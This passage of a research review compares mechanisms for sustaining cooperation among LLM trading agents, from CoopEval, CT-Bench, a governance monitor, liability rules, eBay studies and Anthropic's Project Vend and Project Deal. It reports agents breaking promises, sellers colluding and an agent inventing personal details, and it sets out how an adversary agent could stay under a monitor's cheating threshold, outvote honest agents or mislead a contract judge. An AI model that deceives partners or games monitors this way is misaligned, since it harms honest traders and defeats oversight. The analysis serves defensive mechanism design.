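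A contract attaches a payment to each action, which the player either collects from the other players or pays to them. The players propose contracts and vote on them in the same way, and then each decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If a contract makes a defector pay its partner 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and its partner with 2. Each player then gets more by cooperating, whatever its partner does.

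The table rescales the average payoffs so that universal defection scores 0 and full cooperation scores 1.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, basic | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, extended | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
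| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts have the highest average in CoopEval, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game, the only one with three players. In the three two-player games, contracts average 0.78 and mediation 0.77. Since trade is usually between two agents, these results give little reason to prefer contracts to mediation in a market. In the trust game, plain repetition does better than either.

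Mediation did worse partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when delegating was the better choice. GPT-4o scored 0.243 under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. Signing a contract seems to have been easier. When a contract won the vote, all players usually signed it, and their remaining decision required simpler reasoning.

The proposed contracts were often good, but their quality varied by game. In the public goods game, 94% of them made cooperation at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, most models proposed such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time. Voting made up for some of the bad designs, because a group needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

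Agents can earn very different amounts even when the average is high. Under contracts, Claude earned 0.846 points in the public goods game, less than the 1.037 it earned with no mechanism. Qwen3-30B earned 1.776, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when everyone contributes. Claude's results varied widely between repetitions, so its exact figure is unreliable, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. A newcomer that knows how to write contracts could easily exploit such an agent.

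### Why changing partners hurt

Repetition scored 0.587 when partners stayed the same. The score fell to 0.321 when partners changed and agents saw one another's records. It fell further, to 0.227, when agents saw the extended records, although in theory the additional information should help them tell a thief from an agent that punished a thief.

In their written reasoning, the models occasionally mentioned returning a partner's cooperation when they played repeatedly with the same partner. They did not do so under reputation, where 58% of decisions instead mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions. They also defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. An agent that punishes a thief therefore gets a defection on its own record, so its next partner is likely to punish it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative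 players may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions.

Two further tests in the prisoner's dilemma suggest that the agents were not calculating the value of a good reputation. With basic reputation, the score was 0.54 when the chance of another round was 70%, 0.41 when it was 80% and 0.32 when it was 90%. In theory, the score should have risen, because a good record is more valuable when the game is likely to last longer. Cooperation was also higher when agents saw two rounds of history than when they saw three or four, similar to the decline Liu and colleagues found with longer histories.

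These scores are much lower than those in the gossip and RepuNet experiments, where agents, unlike CoopEval's, could pass judgement in words or cut their links to bad partners. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the reputation systems may have worked poorly because the agents had no way to agree on a norm for reading the records. Tewolde also says that CoopEval ranks particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. The low reputation score is therefore weak evidence against the kind of reputation a trading market would use.

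### What selection changes

Users may switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a calculation in which each model's share of the population grows if it earns more than the others and shrinks if it earns less. All six models start with equal shares, which change over 1,000 steps while the models themselves stay fixed.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
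|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o disappears from the population because it sometimes cooperates with partners that always defect. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that use the mechanism well take over, and cooperation becomes nearly complete. The large differences between these three mechanisms therefore come mostly from models that use them badly. Tewolde and colleagues did not run this calculation for reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on a changing series of partners.

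The scores after selection are a poor guide to the period just after an injection, because selection takes time. It also works only if unsuccessful agents leave, whereas scripted defectors stay however little they earn, and an attacker can keep adding more. The scores with equal shares are a better guide, because the population still contains agents that use the mechanism badly. But even those scores come from models that were all trying to maximise their own points. Tewolde describes tests against deceptive and exploitative adversaries as ongoing work.

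### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

CoopEval's contracts assign a number to each of a few actions, whereas *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies agreements that agents reach through conversation. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model cross a board of sixteen squares. Nearly all the squares are red or blue, and entering one uses up a chip of its colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

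In the main version, a player can promise to pay for a number of its partner's later moves in return for a similar promise. Either side can later break its promise. A trader who delivers before being paid takes the same risk. The six models broke 32% of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues tested three kinds of contract, each negotiated before the first move:

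- A tile contract lists the squares for which each player will pay. The program makes the payments automatically, and a player that has run out of the necessary chips scores zero.
- A natural-language contract covers the same kind of promise, but the conversation itself serves as the contract. At each move, a separate model judges whether the agreement covers it.
- A points contract gives one player a share of the other's final score if the other reaches the goal.

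The table gives averages over the six models. Joint reward is the two players' combined score as a share of the maximum. The last column comes from a second version, in which players swap chips directly and don't have to rely on promises.

| Contract | Both players reach the goal, with promises | Joint reward, with promises | Joint reward, with direct swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
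| Points | 62% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Tile | 79% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Natural language | 57% | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Tile contracts helped most when agents otherwise had to rely on promises. With direct swaps, the gain was only 0.03. The models that did worst without contracts also tended to gain the most. With tile contracts, the share of games in which both Qwen-3-30B players reached the goal rose from 26% to 68%. For Llama Maverick, the share was 95% without contracts and 94% with them.

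On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 46% of games with natural-language contracts, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with tile contracts. The natural-language and tile contracts covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish, so the players still needed other deals. They made half as many of these with natural-language contracts as with tile contracts, and when they refused one, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time. The players seem to have thought that a vague agreement already arranged enough.

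Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved and found three mistakes, so the judge was not the problem. But neither player was instructed to mislead the judge, so the experiment does not show how it would handle a hostile newcomer, who could write ambiguous terms on purpose.

### Unequal bargains

On half of CT-Bench's boards, one player can reach the goal alone and the other can't. With promises instead of contracts, no model ever found an arrangement that left both players better off than if they had ignored each other. Tile contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, while the stronger player's score did not change significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger players failed to see how a contract could open a better route for them and settled for balanced terms.

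Points contracts gave the stronger player more room to exploit its position. On these boards, only one player stood to receive anything from the other in 39% of these contracts, and in 74% for the two Qwen models. With GPT-4.1, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't.

An honest newcomer to a trading group will often be in the weaker position, because the residents already have partners and it has none. A contract that fixes deliveries on both sides could protect it from theft without making the residents worse off. A contract over final earnings could also prevent theft, but it could let the residents keep most of what the newcomer produces. If the newcomer controlled a scarce good, it would be in the stronger position, and an enforceable contract could then help an adversary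 take most of the gains without stealing.

CT-Bench measures single games between copies of the same model, and most models played each board once. Its results on unequal bargaining are useful for designing contracts, but they don't show how a group treats a partner it has never met.

### Why contracts did well in one experiment and badly in another

In Ng and Shen's market, honest agents earned 7% less with contracts than with communication alone. In CoopEval, contracts raised the average score from 0.072 to 0.801. The results probably differ mainly because contracts were compared with different baselines. Without a mechanism, CoopEval's players meet once and know nothing about each other, while the agents in the communication-only market remember every partner and can trade with the same neighbours for 200 rounds.

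The fairer comparison within CoopEval is therefore between contracts and repetition. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game most like a single trade, contracts scored 0.84 and repetition 0.77. This small advantage could easily disappear if signing contracts took time away from trading.

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Wyse and colleagues, tile contracts | Ng and Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Propose, vote and sign once per game | Negotiate for up to eight turns, then accept | Propose, review, sign and deliver for each contract |
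| Terms | A payment for every possible action | Which squares each player pays for | What each side delivers, with a penalty of 6 |
| Breach | Impossible, because the program makes the payments | Only if a player runs out of chips, which costs it its whole score | Possible, and 21% of contracts due ended this way |
| Without a signature | Players choose without payments, and most defect | Players rely on promises | Agents trade directly or find another neighbour |

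In CoopEval, a player signs one contract that covers everything that can happen in the game. In the market, agents had to sign thousands of separate contracts, and even a signed one could fail if an agent had promised goods it didn't have. This kind of failure can't happen in CoopEval, because a player can always choose the cooperative action.

Refusing to sign also hurt players much more in CoopEval, because it returned them to a game in which nearly everyone defected. In the market, an agent could turn down a contract and still trade profitably with a neighbour it trusted.

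But the market's agents hardly used that option. CT-Bench suggests that having contracts may have discouraged them, because its agents sometimes stopped making ordinary deals once they had a contract, even when the contract covered too little. If the market's agents also came to treat contracts as the normal way to trade, they would have lost good exchanges whenever a proposal failed. Counting the direct offers they made and refused would test this.

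CoopEval also includes a fifth game, the stag hunt, in which two players do best, scoring 5 points each, by both choosing a joint project. Neither is tempted to cheat if the other takes part, so the difficulty is coordinating. Contracts were the least useful mechanism here, raising the average score from 3.67 to 4.33. The average was 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition and 4.96 with basic reputation.

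As an earlier section showed, an honest agent in Ng and Shen's market often gains little by cheating once it has produced its goods. Its harder task is to produce the right amount and find partners who want it. That makes the market partly a coordination problem, so contracts should help less. The market resembles the stag hunt only to a limited extent, though, since global reputation did badly in the market and best in the stag hunt. Still, the two sets of results may well be compatible, because contracts help when agents would otherwise cheat but can get in the way when agents would have traded honestly anyway.

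A new run of the market could distinguish between these explanations. Neighbours would sign one contract covering all their later exchanges, and the prompt would encourage them to keep trading directly with everyone else. If the shortfall disappeared, the cause would be having to sign contracts repeatedly.

### A monitor designed to stop collusion

*Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, uses a monitor outside the market to govern agents, so governance does not depend on an agreement between two traders. The monitor applies the rules in what they call a governance graph, which sets out in advance the states an agent can be in, such as warned, fined or suspended, and the events that move it from one state to another. Ng and Shen modelled their monitor on this work.

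The escalating penalties targeted collusion, in which sellers coordinate at the buyers' expense, so success meant that the monitored agents cooperated less. This result shows that such penalties can change how LLM agents behave, but not that they would protect honest trade. The direct evidence on trade is Ng and Shen's single run, in which governance did better than communication alone after the defectors arrived.

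The design of the penalties also affects which strangers the monitor can stop. Suppose an agent robs one partner in each round and moves up Ng and Shen's scale of penalties one step at a time. In the five rounds before its suspension, it takes 15 units of the simple exchange and pays 12 in fines. An agent that compares these figures with what it would earn from honest trade has a good reason to stop. A scripted defector ignores the fines, so only the suspension limits what it takes.

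A covert adversary could avoid the penalties by cheating in two of every five trades, which is within the monitor's 40% limit, and choosing a different partner each time. In the simple exchange, it earns 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12 from five trades, compared with 10 for an honest agent. If the threshold is public, an adversary can stay within it. A lower threshold would catch more adversaries but also more honest agents who occasionally fail to deliver.

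### Liability for hidden quality

Contracts and monitors work poorly if nobody can tell whether an agent delivered what it promised. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* studies this problem with GPT-5.1 agents in markets for expert services, such as repairs or medical treatment. Each market has four experts and four customers. A customer has either a small problem or a big one, and only the expert can tell which. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6.

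Erlei and Meub simulated 50 one-off markets for each combination of rules and instructions. With no rules, customers never approached an expert unless it was instructed to maximise the total gain of both sides. They were right to avoid the self-interested experts, who charged an average of 7 for the expensive treatment but planned to provide the cheap one. That would have solved a customer's problem half the time, for an expected result of 10/2 − 7 = −2.

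A second rule made the treatment visible to the customer, so the expert could charge only for what it had done. Customers then entered some markets and not others, depending on the prices. Under a liability rule, which required experts to solve the customer's problem, all customers took part whatever instructions the experts were given.

Liability did not make the experts honest about prices. Self-interested experts set both prices at about 8, which leaves the customer with 2. The expert keeps 4 on average if it uses the cheap treatment whenever that is enough. Overcharging shifts money from customers to experts without reducing the total.

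The repeated markets described earlier lasted 16 rounds and did not include the liability rule. When experts had no stated objective, letting customers recognise individual experts raised average total income over the 16 rounds from 234 to 322. In otherwise similar markets where experts were told to maximise their own payoff, it lowered income per round from about 15 to 9.75. Reputation based only on a customer's own experience was therefore an unreliable substitute for liability.

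The liability rule in this simulation is stronger than any real one. The program removes the option of leaving a problem unsolved, so nobody has to prove negligence, bring a case or collect damages. The result shows what perfect enforcement would achieve. Liability is attractive in a market that admits strangers because the customer doesn't need to know anything about the expert's past. But it is difficult to build an institution that can establish what the expert did and make the expert pay damages.

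### Leaving punishment to the agents

Without a regulator, agents can pay to punish one another, though each may prefer to let others pay. As described earlier, DeepSeek-V3 rarely punished when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave it the option.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* found that models trained to reason at length tend to free-ride in public goods games. Such models might also leave punishment to others. In CoopEval, however, Gemini without reasoning and Qwen3-30B, a non-reasoning model, also defected when they had no mechanism. With mediation, Gemini scored 0.868 with reasoning and 0.853 without it. In these newer models, the rules of the game made far more difference than whether the model reasoned before answering.

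A hostile newcomer could also use costly punishment to lower the others' gains, which a self-interested agent has no reason to do. At Ng and Shen's ratio of 3 to 1, four adversaries that each spend 10 units could destroy 120, or nearly 7 for each of eighteen honest agents. Because the sanctions are anonymous, the victims might then blame one another.

### What each mechanism asks of a stranger

Of these experiments, only Ng and Shen's market adds strangers to a group that is already cooperating. Together, these experiments support the claim that contracts, mediators and liability can work in ordinary conditions, but they only suggest that trade would recover after strangers join. In CoopEval, a group under a contract or a mediator plays the game once, so it has no earlier level of cooperation to return to.

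What can be compared is how much each mechanism depends on the stranger's cooperation, and how an adversary might take control of it.

| Mechanism | What it needs from a stranger | How an adversary could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | A name that it can't cheaply replace | False reports from several identities |
| Mediator | Delegation of the trade | Votes for unsafe rules, or control of the mediator |
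| Contract | A signature, and something to lose | Votes on the terms, one-sided terms, or a misled judge |
| Monitor | A fixed identity, but no consent | Influence over the thresholds or the evidence |
| Liability | Assets or conduct that the enforcer can reach | Influence over what counts as a solved problem |
| Costly sanctions | Nothing | Anonymous punishment of honest agents |

Contracts that need everyone's signature are especially vulnerable to strangers. In a three-player public goods game, one hostile player can refuse to sign and so block a contract that the other two want. If a stranger refuses a contract between two traders, the honest trader loses one potential partner but can still trade with the rest.

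Voting creates a similar problem for mediators. In Ng and Shen's market, the agents chose the mediator's rules before the first round, so the defectors never had a vote. Suppose the group had voted again after the last wave, with 18 honest agents and 16 defectors. If every honest agent had approved the safe design, it would have won by two votes. If two of them had not approved it, it would have tied with the defectors' choice. An attacker that could create new identities for free could outvote the honest agents even if they all approved the safe design.

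The prompt might have made such mistakes more likely, because it told voters that cancelling a trade when only one side delegates prevents exploitation but may discourage agents from using the mediator. The alternative rules are more dangerous, because Ng and Shen let the side that doesn't delegate act freely. If the winning rule carries out the trade when only one side delegates, an honest agent that delegates can deliver its goods and get nothing back.

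A group can limit these risks by fixing the most important rules before it admits anyone, and by giving newcomers a vote only after they have traded honestly for some time. But this would leave honest newcomers under rules that others wrote. They could refuse to delegate or sign, but if the residents trade only through the mediator or under contract, newcomers who refused could not trade at all.

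## Observations from real marketplaces

Online marketplaces for people have admitted strangers, honest and dishonest, for decades. On the auction site eBay, buyers usually pay first and then wait for the goods, so a seller can keep the money and send nothing. *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) cites five months of eBay data in which 89% of encounters between buyers and sellers were one-off. Research on eBay also covers honest newcomers who join an established market, a case that Ng and Shen's trading experiment left out.

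### What eBay buyers paid a newcomer

In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had one dealer sell under several names to separate the effect of ratings from other differences between sellers. At least fifteen earlier studies had compared eBay sellers with different ratings, but sellers with better ratings may also write better listings or answer questions faster, so the ratings alone may not explain their higher prices.

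The dealer, their co-author John Swanson, sold vintage postcards and had a net score above 2,000, with one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings and sorted his postcards into matched pairs of lots. He chose one lot from each pair at random to sell under his established name and sold the other under a new one. The two lots had the same starting price but went on sale in different weeks. Buyers got the same service from all eight accounts.

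Over twelve weeks, this produced 198 usable pairs. The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts 56%. The established account did better in 81 pairs, worse in 58, and tied in 59, mostly because neither lot sold. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%, so the size of the premium is uncertain.

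Part of the premium may also come from buyers' own experience with Swanson. Buyers who had rated him before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on his established account's lots and 11% of those on the new accounts' lots, counting each bidder once per lot.

Even so, an honest newcomer could trade from the start at a modest discount. This penalty is much milder than the free deliveries or refused first trades in Friedman and Resnick's theory of cheap pseudonyms, and it may be too mild to deter cheats who change their names. Suppose a seller takes a buyer's money and keeps a lot that cost $6. If the seller then loses about $1.23 on each sale under a new name, five sales cancel the gain. But a seller with 2,000 good ratings could rob twenty buyers before leaving, and would then need about 98 discounted sales to cancel the gain. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell from their data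 how often a seller could cheat before destroying a strong reputation.

### One or two bad reviews

In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs, listing one lot in each pair from an account with negative ratings and the other from an account without any. The accounts without negatives sold 16 lots and the others sold 14. Buyers were willing to pay more to the account with negatives in 11 pairs and more to the clean account in 9. The negative ratings had no measurable effect, although 35 pairs are too few to rule out a small one.

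eBay buyers had good reason to care about an early negative rating. In data from one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their sales, compared with 2.50% for sellers with one earlier complaint.

Resnick and colleagues think most buyers never saw the complaints. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the number of positive ratings minus negative ones, and buyers had to click to see the details. The complaints were also vague and came from accounts with no ratings of their own, so buyers who read them may have given them little weight.

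Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction to negative ratings. Sellers' sales grew by 5% a week before their first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. At those rates, a seller with 100 weekly sales would have 163 after ten weeks without a negative rating, but 43 ten weeks after receiving one. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but had much less effect on sales.

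These ratings were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the whole decline. A seller who has become careless may lose customers and attract complaints at the same time. Later complaints arrived faster, perhaps because sellers try less hard once they have lost a perfect record, or because buyers are more willing to complain about a seller others have criticised.

Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have cheated because they planned to leave, as players in a repeated game do when they know which round is last. Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) note in an earlier version of the study that sellers who leave might return under a new identity.

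The earlier version also describes how a member could earn trust cheaply by collecting favourable ratings as a buyer. At the time, eBay added a member's ratings as a buyer to those as a seller, so a future thief could make many small, honest purchases and use the resulting score to attract victims as a seller. Separate scores for buying and selling would close this loophole, as would weighting each rating by the value of the trade.

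### Information compared with a lasting partnership

Real markets combine public ratings with repeated dealings, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to cooperation. Bolton and colleagues separated them in a laboratory experiment with 144 participants, mostly undergraduates. The buyer and seller each started a round with 35 cents. The buyer could send that money to the seller, who then either shipped an item or kept the money. If the seller shipped, both ended up with 50 cents; if not, the seller had 70 cents and the buyer had nothing. Everyone played 30 rounds, half as a buyer and half as a seller.

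The market had three versions. In the strangers market, buyers never met the same seller twice and knew nothing about a seller's past. In the feedback market, buyers also never met the same seller twice, but they saw every shipping decision the seller had made. In the partners market, the same two people traded throughout, and the buyer also saw the seller's past shipping decisions.

The strangers and feedback markets pair buyers with sellers in the same way, so comparing them shows the effect of information. Buyers have a full record of the seller in both the feedback and partners markets, so comparing those two shows the effect of a lasting partnership.

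| Market | How often buyers bought | How often they bought from a seller nobody had yet tried |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 65% |
| Feedback | 56% | 77% |
| Partners | 83% | 93% |

The feedback market completed 2.8 times as many trades as the strangers market, and the partners market completed 1.8 times as many as the feedback market. Game theory predicts no difference between the feedback and partners markets, since a seller who cheats loses future buyers in both. The LLM agents in CoopEval showed a similar pattern.

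Bolton and colleagues give two reasons for the gap, and both matter when strangers join a market. The first is that in the feedback market, the buyer who risked testing a newcomer learned whether the seller was honest, but only later buyers could use that information. In the partners market, the same buyer could use it in every later round. Buying from an untried seller returned an average of 40 cents in the partners market but 31 cents in the feedback market, less than the 35 cents a buyer could keep by not buying. The 31-cent average implies that untried sellers in the feedback market shipped about 62% of the time, below the 70% a buyer needs to break even.

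The earlier trial-trade calculation favoured testing strangers because the tester could keep trading with an honest one. If partners change every round, the tester gets only the first trade, and with these payoffs testing is worthwhile only if at most 30% of strangers are thieves. Buyers in a large market with good public records may therefore test too few newcomers, unless someone pays the first buyer for the risk.

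The second reason is that a bad experience with one seller reduced buyers' trust in the others. When a seller in the feedback market had shipped the last order, buyers bought 67% of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but 58% of the time if another seller had cheated them. The seller's own record had a larger effect, about 30 percentage points, but the 9-point difference shows that thieves reduced honest sellers' sales. This is a mild form of the spreading suspicion that Kandori described, and it appeared even though buyers could see reliable records. Bolton and colleagues suggest telling buyers how often sellers in the whole market deliver, which could reassure a buyer who has just been unlucky, but would increase distrust in a market that had filled with thieves.

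The participants knew which round was the last, and trade in the feedback and partners markets held up until the final two rounds, when it collapsed. Much of the honesty therefore depended on the expectation of future trade. Some sellers still shipped in their final round, when they had nothing to gain from it.

### Claude as a shopkeeper and a trader

LLM agents have begun to trade real goods, but only on a small scale in the cases Anthropic has published. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped run the experiment. The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged Claude over Slack.

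The shop lost money in this phase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes how employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost. The employees broke no promises, so a reputation system that records failed deliveries would not have flagged them.

In a second phase, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools and instructions, and it became profitable. Anthropic reports that the agent dealt much better with customers who acted in good faith. But it was still eager to please, which made it an easy target for staff who set out to exploit it. Good results with honest partners are therefore little evidence of how an agent will handle a hostile one. Anthropic had not added any defences against such customers, so the weakness may not be hard to fix.

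Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used agents on both sides of each trade. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

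Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and the other two gave each employee an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across items that sold in at least two runs, Opus earned an average of $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

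The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. A newcomer with a stronger model could therefore take a larger share of the gains from trade without cheating or prompting a complaint. Reputation scores would not reveal this loss, and a contract would enforce the unequal terms.

Honest agents can also mislead their partners. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent invented personal details, including a recent move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that the agent was imitating a person chatting online. The outing went ahead, so the false details did no harm. But a market that expelled agents for any false statement would have removed one that kept its agreement.

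Neither project shows an adversary joining an established group of trading agents. In Project Vend, the adversaries were people dealing with a single shop. In Project Deal, the agents represented colleagues who had volunteered and would meet in person. Anthropic says it did not make that market especially competitive or adversarial, and it describes no agents joining late. The 186 deals show that agents can complete ordinary trades for real goods, but they don't show how a group of agents would respond to an adversary.

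### How agents differ from people

Evidence from people is therefore the best available on markets with real stakes, but LLM agents differ from people in ways that could change the results, including how they remember. Cheated buyers in the experiment by Bolton and colleagues became warier of everyone, and nobody could erase their memory of being cheated. An LLM agent's distrust depends on what its program keeps in the prompt. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would not fit in the text the model could process at once. The agent can be wary of a customer who exploited it last week only if it made a note of this and looks it up.

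Agents may also read records more thoroughly than people do. eBay buyers may have overlooked early complaints because they had to click to see them, but a program can put every complaint in an agent's prompt. LLM agents might then punish a newcomer's first failure much more than eBay buyers did. This would help against thieves, but it would also make false complaints more damaging.

Taking on a new identity is probably harder for a person than for a program. eBay let members register again for free, but their reputation started from zero and a symbol appeared next to their name for the first 30 days. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the time and skill needed to become a seller may keep dishonest people out. A program could open many accounts, make small honest trades on all of them and wait out any trial period with almost no effort. Project Deal avoided this problem because each agent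 belonged to a known employee, an arrangement close to the one-time identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed.

Because reviews arrive late, a dishonest seller can rob more buyers if it trades faster. Swanson's business listed dozens of items a week, so a dishonest seller of that size could rob only a few dozen buyers before the first complaints appeared. If an agent took 500 orders a day and buyers started to complain after five days, it could collect payment for 2,500 orders before its rating changed. In Ng and Shen's market, victims learn of a theft in the same round, so a thief has much less time. Limiting a new seller's unfinished orders would reduce the damage even if reviews remained slow.

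Real platforms also act against cheats in ways that most simulations leave out. Amazon's market for used books handles the buyer's payment. Few eBay buyers used the available escrow service, which held their money until the goods arrived. eBay also pursued fraud and had rules on fake ratings from second accounts, threats of bad ratings and trade in ratings. Victims could also go to the authorities. Bolton and colleagues cite 49,711 formal complaints to a US fraud centre in 2001, 63% of which concerned auctions, missing goods or missing payments.

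eBay's low complaint rate therefore reflects these measures as well as the ratings. In Ng and Shen's market, by contrast, no rule could remove a defector for good. A real platform could close a thief's account after one theft, but it would first have to establish who was at fault, and the thief might already have opened another account.
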